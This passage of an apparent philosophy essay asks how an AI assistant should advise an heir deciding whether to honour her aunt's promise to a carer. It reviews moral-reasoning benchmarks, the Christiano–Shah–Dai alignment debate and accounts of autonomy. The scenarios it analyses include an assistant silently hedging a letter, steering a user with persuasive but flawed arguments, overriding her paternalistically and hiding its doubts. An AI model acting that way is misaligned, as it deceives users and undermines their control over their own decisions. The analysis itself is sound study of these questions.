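Liu and colleagues doubt that advice would make people reflect, because they can ignore it. That may well be true of someone choosing a restaurant, but the heir is already reflecting and has asked for help with it.

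They are more hopeful about a narrower advisor for doctors, because clinical medicine already has widely shared principles and trained ethicists who could help design it. Families have no agreed code for handling promises to carers. But work on general advisors continues, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models.

### Taking an assistant's word for it

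If the heir asks for a verdict and acts on it without understanding the reasons, that is moral deference. Many philosophers find this troubling even when the adviser is reliable.

Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills holds that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys several explanations of what might be wrong with trusting other people's moral claims. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or it may not be possible to pass it on by telling someone. People may also have a duty to seek moral understanding and use it in their judgements, or deference may damage their character.

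Other philosophers explain the problem in terms of moral worth. On this view, as *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes it, an action based on "you told me so" lacks at least some of the worth it would otherwise have. If the heir pays because an assistant told her to, the carer gets her £20,000, but the heir has not responded to the reasons the money was owed.

Sarah McGrath raises a puzzle about moral deference. People readily defer to experts about science and geography. If there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than trusting an atlas. Yet it does seem odder, and some philosophers take this as evidence against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

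Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) denies that trusting moral testimony poses any special problem. She points out that people ask for moral advice all the time, and gives examples that don't seem disturbing. In one, a couple whose parents are helping to pay for their wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more from the richer family. In another, Anna, a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region, can't decide how much to tell her family. She goes back and forth, much as the heir does, and then asks a friend whose judgement she trusts.

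Sliwa gives two reasons why taking such advice can be sensible:

- **Bias.** The couple will have to find the money themselves if nobody else pays, so they have an interest in concluding that the request is fair. Knowing that they may be biased doesn't tell them how far to correct for it. A friend with nothing at stake can judge better.
- **Skill.** Some people are better than others at telling whether something is unfair, just as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a student misses. Sliwa thinks that this skill comes largely from practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be more sensitive to unfairness than an only child.

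Sliwa thinks the disturbing cases have other explanations. In one, Sam phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, which is alarming because he shouldn't need to ask. More generally, she thinks such cases are disturbing because the agent is morally ignorant or has ulterior motives, or because the question is controversial.

Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) gives Hills a simpler reply, that the value of understanding doesn't show that people should avoid relying on testimony, even as part of a continuing inquiry. The heir could accept the assistant's verdict provisionally, send the carer a holding letter and keep thinking about why the verdict might be right.

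Sliwa's point about bias applies fairly well to an AI assistant. The assistant gains nothing if the heir keeps the money, though it may have learned to please whoever is using it. Her point about skill is harder to apply, because the practice she has in mind comes from living among other people. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, has similar doubts about moral expertise. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* follows Sparrow in observing that people readily take a financial adviser's word about loans but rarely regard anyone as a theoretical expert on morality. If they did meet such an expert, that person probably wouldn't have become one by studying.

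A language model has been trained on more writing about promises than anyone alive has read, but it has never had to keep a promise when doing so meant giving something up. Its judgement may still be useful, since people also learn to read X-rays by seeing thousands of examples. But the heir usually trusts a friend's moral judgement because she has seen it turn out well, and she has no comparable record for the assistant. Researchers have tried to supply part of that record.

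### How well models reason about moral problems

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about moral dilemmas, regardless of which side they choose. A team of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 scenarios, about 23 for each. A criterion might require the model to mention a particular person's interests or avoid a harmful suggestion, and each is weighted by importance. The model advises a person in 59% of the scenarios and has to act on its own in the rest.

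The researchers ran 14 models on 500 of the scenarios, and another language model checked their reasoning against the criteria.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 69.1% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 71.0% (Qwen3-30B) |
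| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.1% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Helping the person towards a decision | 50.1% | 27.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 71.1% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% (gpt-oss-120b) | 85.5% (GPT-5-mini) |

Models were much better at avoiding harm than at weighing reasons against each other, which is the part the heir finds hard. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32.3% of the criteria for helping the person towards a decision. The researchers often found its reasoning detached, ending in a "nuanced compromise" with no concrete steps. The philosophers who wrote the criteria evidently thought good moral reasoning involves more than listing considerations.

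The scoring did not require one particular conclusion. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

In a separate set of 150 examples, the researchers told the models to reason within a given moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but only 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. An assistant with the same strengths might, like the sample answer above, tell the heir more about duties and consequences than about what loyalty to her aunt would look like.

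These scores are an imperfect guide to what the heir would read. The main results measure the quality of a model's reasoning before it answers (often from only a summary), which was only loosely related to the quality of the final answer. Longer reasoning also tends to satisfy more criteria, so the researchers published a second score that corrects for length.

Galatolo and colleagues' benchmark, AMAeval, tests how well a model turns a general value into a specific rule. The model is given a dilemma and a value such as loyalty, and has to state what that value requires in the situation. It then has to judge whether the consequences of each possible action fit the rule. For the heir, loyalty might mean keeping her aunt's promise or carrying out the will her aunt signed.

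The study tested 18 open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen 2.5-32B had the best overall score, 62.19 on a scale that runs to about 100. All the models were worse at deriving a rule from a value than at applying a rule. When the models graded reasoning they had not written, the most accurate one matched the human judges on 42% of derivations and 71% of applications. Some models did far better when they wrote the reasoning themselves, scoring as high as 98% for applying a rule. But an automatic grader gave those scores, and it was right only about 75% of the time on test examples.

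It is also useful for an assistant to recognise when a question is open. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave people and language models the same 14 choices between two patients, repeating them 60 times for each model. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. Across eight models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Letting the models choose to flip a coin did not help much, and neither did rewording that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

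*Who Gets the Kidney?* defends comparing one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people on the grounds that users all consult the same model, so its lack of variation reaches everyone. The models could also be rigid in how they weighed different factors. People generally favoured younger patients but sometimes made an exception for an older one in better health, whereas the two DeepSeek models always picked the younger patient. An assistant that reasoned like this about the heir might decide the case on the lack of a written promise alone.

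Training can make models express indecision more often, but not necessarily in the cases where people are undecided. The researchers trained four small models on 3,960 decisions that people had made. The models began to express indecision, but over 60% of the time they did so in cases where the people had been decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people had been undecided. An assistant with this fault might tell the heir that there are two sides to lying to the carer, and then tell her flatly that the promise is binding.

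People nevertheless rate AI advice highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to 20 dilemmas in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist, with answers GPT-4 wrote in a similar style. Members of the public, MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The expert panel chose it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small to show a real preference.

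A second experiment, with 642 people, tested whether knowing the source matters. Of those asked before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather consult a human expert than an AI. Among people who read both answers, 53.2% of those who saw the sources labelled preferred Appiah's, as did 46.3% of those who saw no labels. These were separate groups, and the first chose an adviser while the others compared two texts, so the lower percentages don't show that individuals changed their minds.

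Another study found an even stronger preference for AI advice. *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* (The Decoder) reports that 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas above Appiah's on almost every measure.

Neither result shows that the advice was right. Meincke and colleagues measured how useful it seemed to people imagining themselves in someone else's position. Appiah's explanation, which Terwiesch passed on to Knowledge at Wharton, is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". The average view might serve the heir well if her case is ordinary, but it would help less if her aunt's promise was unusual in a way that most people's opinions don't allow for. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies and may well reason better, but a high rating from readers would still not show that they do.

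### When to stop at the considerations

A balanced answer is appropriate only when the question is reasonably open. If the heir knows that her aunt mentioned a promise, but asks whether to tell the carer that her aunt never did, the assistant should say that the lie would be wrong, rather than treat avoiding an argument as an equally strong consideration. And if an heir is confused about the law, the assistant should not list her mistake among the reasons for refusing.

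The assistant therefore has to judge which questions are open, which is partly a moral judgement. Galatolo and colleagues criticise Giubilini and Savulescu's filters for a similar reason, since deciding which principles to rule out means taking a position on right and wrong. The assistant can't avoid this judgement, but people disagree much less about lying to a carer than about inherited promises.

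An answer can also include too many considerations. The heir can take in six, but a model that tried to satisfy every criterion in a benchmark like MoReBench might give her more than twenty. If Liu and colleagues are right about selective acceptance, a long list would make it easier for her to find a reason for whatever she already wanted to do. The assistant could give her the few considerations most likely to change her decision and offer to share the rest.

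Even a short list of considerations could keep her undecided, because each reason for paying may remind her of a reason for refusing. She has been going back and forth for three weeks and the carer is still waiting for an answer, so a recommendation would probably help her more than a seventh consideration.

She might stop thinking once she has a recommendation. Landes and colleagues warn that people who follow unexplained moral advice get less practice at moral judgement and could become worse at it, much as drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. They would then be helpless whenever the adviser was unavailable. The comparison is suggestive, but it is not evidence about moral skills. The risk is also more worrying for someone who consults an assistant about every quarrel than for someone who inherits an estate once in her life.

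The assistant can reduce the danger by giving the reasons and asking the heir which way she leans before it offers a view. If she asks what it would do, it might write, "The promise wasn't yours, but she may have counted on the money, so I would offer her part of it. I would pay the full amount if she gave up other work because of the promise, and nothing if it was only a passing remark."

This gives her a recommendation she can argue with. If she knows the carer never gave up any work, she can see which part of the advice doesn't apply. She could also read only as far as "part of the money" and ask for the letter, and the assistant would then have given her what she wanted, in at least one sense.

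## Whether trying to do what the user wants already settles the matter

On one view, an assistant that sincerely tries to do what the heir wants needs no further guidance. It can work out for itself whether a letter, a question or a list of reasons would serve her best, and if it chooses badly, the remedy is a more capable assistant with the same aims. Christiano and Shah defended a similar view in 2018, in the online discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment, and Dai argued against it.

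### Wanting to help and knowing how

Shah split the task of building a helpful AI into motivation (getting it to try to do what people want) and competence (making it able to succeed). People often have one without the other. A friend may truly want to help the heir but is unlikely to always know what would be best for her. Shah thought motivation was more urgent because an AI that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to make catastrophic ones.

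Applied to the heir, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An assistant is aligned with the heir if it is trying to do what she wants.
2. She wants to understand her own values well enough to make a decision she can stand by.
3. A well-motivated assistant will realise this, so it will try to help her understand them and avoid drastic steps in the meantime.
4. If its help turns out badly, it lacked skill, and there was nothing wrong with its motives.
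5. Researchers can therefore work on motivation first and treat the skill as a separate problem.

Dai accepted only part of the third step. Dai agreed that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help, but replied that helping seems much harder than seeing that one should, and that the AI may be unable to tell which actions are drastic before it knows what people value. This casts doubt on the fifth step, because if unskilled help can change what the heir values, there may be nobody left who wants a later, more skilful assistant to correct the mistake.

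Shah thought an AI could limit the damage by checking with people first, just as most employees know what they can do on their own and what needs their manager's approval. Dai answered that checking is also risky, because the person may not be able to handle the question safely. The AI would then have to break it into smaller questions and infer from her answers what she would say about the whole. Shah suggested gradually expanding what AIs do, so that people have time to deliberate before they approve anything important. The heir's assistant could follow both suggestions by asking one manageable question today and waiting until she has slept to deal with the £20,000.

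The two parts may also be hard to separate. Dai imagined a well-meaning person (or a perfect imitation of one) who carelessly asks a powerful question-answering machine something unsafe and causes a disaster. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, then said the distinction doesn't really apply to a system made up of several agents. Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. The heir's assistant would be in a similar position if it asked another model for the strongest argument on each side and passed on whatever came back.

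### How sincere help can corrupt someone's values

Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, perhaps imperceptibly, to make the system misjudge them. They also become unreliable when conditions differ from those in training. Dai saw no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses. AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer them temptations they can't resist. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either at people's request or in a sincere attempt to help.

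The heir might receive this argument for paying: "You accepted everything your aunt left. Nobody can take the assets and refuse the debts, so you owe the carer £20,000." This fair-sounding argument assumes that the promise is a debt, which is what she was unsure about. An equally tidy argument for refusing would be: "Promises exist so that people can rely on each other. Your aunt has died, so nobody is relying on her now." This overlooks the carer, who may well be relying on the aunt's promise.

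An assistant can produce such arguments without being dishonest, simply by looking for whatever will end her doubt. Suppose it considers 100 arguments, 80 sound and 20 flawed. The heir would find 10% of the sound ones convincing but 30% of the flawed ones, since a flawed argument can leave out awkward facts. That leaves 8 sound arguments and 6 flawed ones that would convince her. If the assistant picks one of these 14 at random, the chance that it is flawed is 43%, although only 20% of the original arguments were flawed. The numbers are invented, but selecting for persuasiveness raises the chance of picking a flawed argument whenever people find flawed arguments more convincing than sound ones.

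Shah pointed out that explicit reasoning can catch quick judgements that have gone wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But the check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when someone is confident enough in one to override the other. The heir may be wavering because her intuition and reasoning disagree. If so, an assistant that talks her out of wavering removes a warning that one of her arguments is bad.

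Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that someone whose grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people should listen to the gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of situations, so they give little guidance on, for example, whether someone may shut down a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. By that standard, the heir's instincts deserve some weight, because people have been making promises and inheriting property for a very long time.

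Other people's assistants are also a danger, because an AI aligned with Alice may help her manipulate Bob if she wants to. The carer could ask her own assistant for the letter most likely to get her the money, and it could write one that exploits the heir's grief. Shah hoped that people's own AIs would defend them against this, but granted that defence might be much harder than attack.

Christiano agreed that the corruption of values is a real problem but considered it distinct from alignment and in need of its own name. He thought working out how people ought to deliberate could probably wait until they were deliberating, while helping them avoid errors might be more urgent. The heir is already deliberating, so both tasks are urgent.

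### What the options amount to on different views of morality

Christiano preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how those values evolve. Dai objected that this wording takes sides in metaethics. Mathematicians' beliefs evolve too, but many mathematicians would say that they want true beliefs, and that their preferences about how to change their minds are only guesses about how to reach the truth. If there are moral facts, the heir's preference for sleeping on the decision is likewise a guess about how to find out what she owes.

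According to Dai, the wording makes the problem look easier than it may be, because an assistant could just follow the user's preferences about how her views should change. It also makes failure look less serious, because the heir's views are still her own even if they drift for no good reason. But if there is a fact about the promise, she may have got it wrong and left the carer unpaid.

Christiano did not think the problem was easier without moral facts. A person can be wrong about which action she wants her robot to take because she doesn't know everything relevant, and she can be wrong about how she wants her values to change for the same reason. If there are moral facts, it is reasonable to want to end up with the truth. He asked for an example of an error that is possible only if moral realism is true.

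Dai gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to help her find her true values by a particular method. Suppose the heir writes, "I'll go with whatever I feel at breakfast. Just remind me to decide." On Dai's account, if there are no moral facts, the assistant can check only whether she really wants to decide that way. If there are, it can also consider whether her feelings at breakfast are any guide to what she owes, and warn her or decline to help if they aren't.

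Christiano answered that he had not meant "want" so narrowly. In ordinary English, someone helping a person get what she wants makes a mistake if they fail to mention a consideration that would completely change her mind.

This reply removes much of the disagreement. The heir would presumably like to know if her method is unreliable, so the assistant should warn her whether or not there are moral facts. The disagreement matters only if she doesn't care about reliability, or if she would reflect carefully and still get the answer wrong. But the reply means that "do what the user wants" settles less than it seemed to. Christiano used "want" to mean an idealisation that he called hard to define, and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The instruction gives no answer in the narrow sense of "want" if the heir wants two incompatible things. The idealised sense gives the assistant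 a good aim, but the assistant still has to know what the idealisation is.

The same letter or question can therefore be doing quite different things for her.

| | There are moral facts | The right answer is what she would accept after reflection | There is nothing to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the refusal | Helps her do wrong if she owes the money, even if she never regrets it | Serves her only if she would still send it after thinking it through | Carries out a choice she may not have made yet |
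| Hedge | Insures her against being wrong about the promise | Bets on the conclusion she would reach | Divides the money between two of her own attitudes |
| Ask questions | Gathers evidence, including her own fallible judgement | Starts her reflecting, and may affect where she ends up | Helps her form a view |
| Lay out the considerations | Points to what makes refusing right or wrong | Gives her material to reflect on | Shows her what she would be choosing |
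| Recommend an answer | Tells her, correctly or not, what she owes | Predicts her own later verdict | Invites her to share an attitude |

If there are moral facts, the heir's credence of 0.4 is the probability that she really is bound. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which Dai posted in November 2025, concludes that if moral realism is true, aligning AI with human values would be pointless, and designers should build AI that finds and follows the moral truth. Dai adds that this would be disastrous if realism is false. An assistant built that way might offer the carer the money whatever the heir had asked for. But the conclusion seems too quick, because one of the moral facts could be that the decision is hers to make.

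On the reflection view, the 0.4 is the probability that she would conclude she is bound. But her conclusion may depend on how she reflects. Christiano's idealised person can have whatever experiences she believes are best for reaching correct views, so the idealised heir might spend a month doing the carer's job. She might equally start with her aunt's bank statements and form a different view of what the carer was owed. If both conclusions survived any further thought, there would be no single verdict for an assistant to predict.

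The last column permits less than it seems to. Dai argues that if noncognitivism is true (roughly, if moral judgements express attitudes and aren't true or false), people cannot be wrong about their values, so it doesn't matter how they think about them. A self-described anti-realist who replied to another of Dai's 2025 posts disagreed, saying that reflection may have no single correct endpoint but that there are certainly bad ways to go about it. The heir could still rely on a false belief about what her aunt said, contradict herself, or fall for a trick.

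Hedging changes most in this column. Being unsure of an answer can feel the same as being undecided between two ways of thinking, but more evidence only helps someone who is unsure of the answer. If the heir is undecided between ways of thinking, 0.4 isn't the probability of anything. She might still like paying half as a compromise, but a calculation of expected choiceworthiness would give her no reason to do so.

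Dai advises looking for designs that turn out acceptably on every metaethical position that people currently find plausible. Accurate considerations do well by that test, because the heir can use them under all three positions. A verdict without reasons is useful mainly if an answer exists and the assistant is more likely than she is to find it.

### Metaphilosophical paternalism

In a 2019 list of open questions, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, Dai asked what would happen if people decided what to do with the benefits of advanced AI "using their own philosophical faculties". If the outcome would probably be bad, what Dai called metaphilosophical paternalism might be needed. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what counts as doing it well. Metaphilosophical paternalists would override people's ways of working out what is good,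 rather than overriding their choices for their own good as ordinary paternalists do.

Dai returned to the subject in a 2025 draft, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*. Dai suggests that alignment researchers tend to imagine users like themselves, who know their values are uncertain and are willing to reflect on them. An AI could help such people in fairly commonsense ways, by keeping them safe and giving them time and resources to think.

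But Dai believes that competition for status drives most people's morality, sometimes to extremes that feel like progress to the people involved. The draft's example is filial piety in China, which became so demanding that people held someone up as a model for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. It isn't obvious what it means to help a person whose values can shift like this and who has no interest in examining them. An AI might have to do the philosophy on that person's behalf.

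The heir is closer to the reflective users. A different heir might agree with whichever cousin called last. An assistant that did her moral thinking for her would decide for itself whether the promise is binding. If it decided that the promise is, it would write the offer or steer the conversation until she asked for one.

Dai gives one of the best reasons not to build such an assistant. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* describes how Dai, as an intern with no experience in that branch of cryptography, quickly broke a random-number generator that a confident colleague had designed for a product. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to use a home-made scheme until others have tried hard to break it.

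Philosophers are as prone to overconfidence as cryptographers but can rarely refute each other as cleanly, so Dai warns against building any highly consequential system that depends on a contested philosophical idea. An assistant that decided for millions of people what counts as good moral reasoning would be such a system. One reader objected that the comparison is incomplete because philosophers, unlike cryptographers, have no well-tested schemes to fall back on. Leaving the decision with the heir is a fallback of sorts, though even that assumes her own reasoning is good enough.

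It would also be hard to tell whether the assistant was doing its job, because an heir it had corrected and an heir it had misled would both end up agreeing with it, and both might thank it. Shah raised the more practical objection in 2018 that if the AI's conclusions don't come from what its users would want on reflection, it is unclear where they should come from or why anyone would use it. An heir whose assistant overruled her would probably write the letter herself.

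A paternalist must also be very sure of being right, and that confidence makes manipulation tempting. In a related discussion, Dai said that manipulating people might be acceptable if their values were very likely to be wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same in return. Cousins on opposite sides of a family quarrel could each think that about the other.

The strongest argument for paternalism is the scale of the possible harm. Dai fears that unreflective people with godlike powers could reshape the universe around essentially random values, which would be as bad as a takeover by unaligned AI. Someone could accept paternalism to prevent that and still reject it for a letter about £20,000. The assistant can also take a much milder step with the heir who follows her cousins, by pointing out that she has changed her mind after every phone call and asking what she thinks when nobody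 has rung.

### Whether an assistant can doubt and still be loyal

In a December 2025 post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that anyone who reasons well about metaethics today, including an AI, should be uncertain about it. An AI that gives some credence to moral realism can't be sure that it ought to serve its users, because they may want something that is objectively wrong. If an assistant came to think that refusal would wrong the carer, it would then have a reason to side with her.

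Dai worries that training an AI to be loyal could suppress such thoughts, push it towards whichever metaethical view makes loyalty easiest to justify, or teach it to hide its doubts. A commenter on the post suggested having one system do philosophical research with no stake in the outcome while others only follow instructions. One agent can also have both doubts and loyalties. A solicitor can suspect that her client is behaving badly, tell him so, and still write his letter honestly. But she can resign, and she works under professional rules that others have long debated.

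### How much the two sides thought it mattered

The two sides also put rough numbers on their views in 2018. Christiano thought AI had a better than one-in-three chance of becoming solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", and that misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future, an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. Christiano guessed that influencing how society's values change in other ways was about ten times less cost-effective than alignment work.

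Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as great a risk as badly motivated AI, and put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mainly on motivation and none on corruption, and argued that at least two should work on corruption even if Christiano was right about the factor of ten. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one, so they more or less agreed on what the field should do next despite disagreeing widely about the size of the risk. All of these figures were guesses, and neither had data that could have persuaded the other.

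In later discussions, Christiano called the disagreement mild and quantitative. He suggested that developers could build AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they really want, and that designers of potentially manipulative technologies could choose default settings with care. Dai wrote in 2025 that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and proposed solutions, but Dai was not convinced that the solutions work.

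Dai has since put more weight on slowing AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this could take several decades, so it may be impossible in time without a long pause. In another comment, Dai writes that a good future seems to need a method of moral reflection so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. Forethought's June 2026 interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether people need such a breakthrough before they can trust AIs on questions about the long-run future, and whether well-designed institutions might be enough without philosophical agreement.

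Others have become more hopeful, including David Dalrymple, a researcher known for trying to make AI safe through mathematical proof. By the time of his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, he had moved towards moral realism and put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Dai's warning about contested metaethics applies to this optimism as much as to pessimism.

### What more capable models could resolve

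A more capable assistant could do much of what Christiano and Shah treat as a matter of competence. It could notice that the argument about assets and debts assumes its own conclusion. In the earlier example, an assistant that discarded nine in ten flawed arguments before choosing a convincing one would cut the chance of showing her a flawed one from 43% to 7%. It could also recognise that the carer's letter plays on her grief, and predict more accurately what she would think after a month.

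The assistant could test some of those predictions by recording them, keeping them from her, and comparing them with what she thinks a month later. If it advised her in the meantime, her agreement would be weak evidence, since the advice might have caused it.

It is harder to see how greater capability would show whether the promise binds her. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this in *Can AI do philosophy?* but argues that AIs may still do good philosophy and might find good arguments that nobody has thought of. However, a 2026 Forethought podcast episode discusses whether people could tell that an AI was better than any human at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work beyond one's own level. It also covers the danger that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird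 and so lock in something mediocre.

An AI that reasons badly about morality might at least know that it does. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* thinks that AIs will probably lack this self-knowledge by default, but that it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical skill. It would immediately help the heir, because an assistant that knew its limits could tell her which of its claims she can check and which are only its opinion.

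Greater capability also makes the original danger worse. An assistant that understands the heir well enough to spot a misleading argument could also write one, even unintentionally if it were trying to give her relief. Even if the assistant could perfectly predict her views after reflection, it would still have to decide whether to act on that prediction, tell her, or let her get there by herself.

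## What respect for the user's autonomy requires

If an assistant could tell that the heir would choose to pay after a month's thought, it could draft the offer tonight and spare her the month. Whether that would respect her autonomy depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers have given several accounts of it.

### Three accounts of autonomy

The simplest account is that people are autonomous when nobody interferes with their choices. John Stuart Mill defended this kind of freedom in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that others may reason or plead with someone but not compel her for her own good. On this account, the heir's choice is her own as long as nobody forces or deceives her, however little thought she has given it.

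Other philosophers ask whether a person endorses the desires she acts on. Harry Frankfurt observed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish the craving did not move him. If he takes the drug, he is acting on a desire he rejects, even though nobody has interfered with him. In a 1988 book, Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them, free from manipulation. The heir would like to keep £20,000. On the endorsement account, the question is whether, on reflection, she accepts acting on that wish.

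The most demanding account of autonomy requires people to reason about whether their aims are worth having. Emanuel and Emanuel argued in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) that autonomous people critically assess their values, decide whether those values are desirable, affirm them, and are then free to act on them. The Emanuels think people do this partly with the help of others who know them well.

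Their account is therefore relational, meaning that other people can help someone become autonomous as well as get in her way. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* cites the related criticism that defining autonomy as freedom from interference neglects the social context of decisions. The heir's context includes her sister, her memories of her aunt, and a carer she may meet in the village shop.

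The accounts give different verdicts on what the assistant might do.

| | Non-interference | Endorsement on reflection | Reasoning about one's ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the refusal without comment | Respects her choice | Unclear, since she hasn't endorsed refusing | Gives no help, and may end her thinking early |
| Hedge silently | Deceives her about her own letter | Acceptable if she would approve later | Hides the reasons from her |
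| Offer a compromise openly | Respects her choice | Good if she can stand by the compromise | Gives her another option to think about |
| Ask questions | Fine, unless she has to answer to get her letter | Helps her find out what she endorses | Helps if she has to give reasons |
| Lay out the considerations | Fine if they are accurate | Gives her something to reflect on | Helps her weigh her aims |
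| Recommend an answer | Fine if she can ignore it | May replace her view with the assistant's | Helps if it comes with reasons |

On the non-interference account, the best option is to write the refusal without comment, because the heir gets the letter she asked for and can still throw it away. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over an AI-generated text does not by itself give a user control over the action the text carries out. The heir might approve every sentence of the letter without considering whether she wants to send one.

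Silent hedging shows a weakness in the endorsement account. If the heir discovered next spring that the assistant had added "at present" to her refusal without telling her, she might be glad. But she would still have signed a letter without knowing what it committed her to.

The accounts also differ on how to respond to an heir who writes, "You decide. I'll sign whatever you write." On the non-interference account, the assistant can decide, because she has chosen to hand over the decision. On the endorsement account, it matters whether she is content to be someone who delegates this kind of decision or is only exhausted. On the reasoning account, the assistant has a reason not to decide for her, though it could still explain its own answer and ask what she thinks of it.

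Taken too far, the reasoning account would justify lecturing people who only wanted a letter. But an assistant can respect someone's ability to reason without making her use it at that moment. If the heir says she has thought enough, insisting on more reflection would treat her as a pupil. Under the reasoning account, the assistant has a reason to offer help with the decision, and under the non-interference account, it has a reason to stop if she declines.

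### Four models of the doctor and patient

Doctors dealt with undecided people long before AI assistants existed. Emanuel and Emanuel described four models for doing so in a paper that the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* calls influential. Patient autonomy means something different in each model.

| Model | What the doctor does | What autonomy means | Closest option for the heir |
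|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decides what is best and selects information to win the patient's consent | Agreeing, now or later | Hedging silently |
| Informative | Gives all the relevant facts and carries out the patient's choice | Control over the decision | Writing the letter, with any facts she lacks |
| Interpretive | Helps the patient work out what she values and which treatment fits | Self-understanding | Asking questions |
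| Deliberative | Discusses which values are worth having and recommends a course | Moral self-development | Laying out the considerations with a recommendation |

An assistant that lays out the considerations without a recommendation falls between the informative and interpretive models. If it writes the letter without comment, it does less than any of the four models requires, since even the informative doctor, who never gives an opinion, has to describe the alternatives and their risks.

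Emanuel and Emanuel illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman who has early breast cancer. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor has already asked a radiation therapist to visit her. The informative doctor gives her survival rates and mentions that she could join a clinical trial.

The interpretive doctor suggests that the patient wants to fight the cancer but also needs time to rebuild her life, so radiotherapy without chemotherapy might suit her, and then asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor recommends radiotherapy and joining a chemotherapy trial, partly because the trial would help women who face the same choice in future.

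The last two doctors have the same patient and the same medical facts, but they give different advice about chemotherapy. The deliberative doctor introduced a value the patient had not mentioned, helping future patients. An assistant would do the same if it told the heir that people should honour the promises of the dead.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They object that the informative model assumes patients already have fixed values and lack only facts, when people are often unsure what they want. The interpretive model corrects this, but it leaves no room for a doctor to say that a patient should value her health more. They also warn that a hurried doctor using the interpretive model may impose his own values while claiming to describe the patient's. An assistant could easily do this to the heir by writing, "It sounds as though loyalty matters most to you."

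Critics of the deliberative model reply that doctors have no special knowledge of which values matter most, and that a patient's treatment should not depend on which doctor she sees. They add that patients come for treatment, not moral discussion. Emanuel and Emanuel answer that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman picks an obstetrician who favours fewer tests. They also distinguish persuading patients from imposing values on them, and compare the deliberative doctor to a good teacher.

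They accept that other models suit some situations. One of their examples is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned. It has now returned, a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she no longer knows what to do. They think the interpretive model is probably right for her, because her values are clear but in conflict. The heir may be in a similar position if she values both loyalty to her aunt and her family's security.

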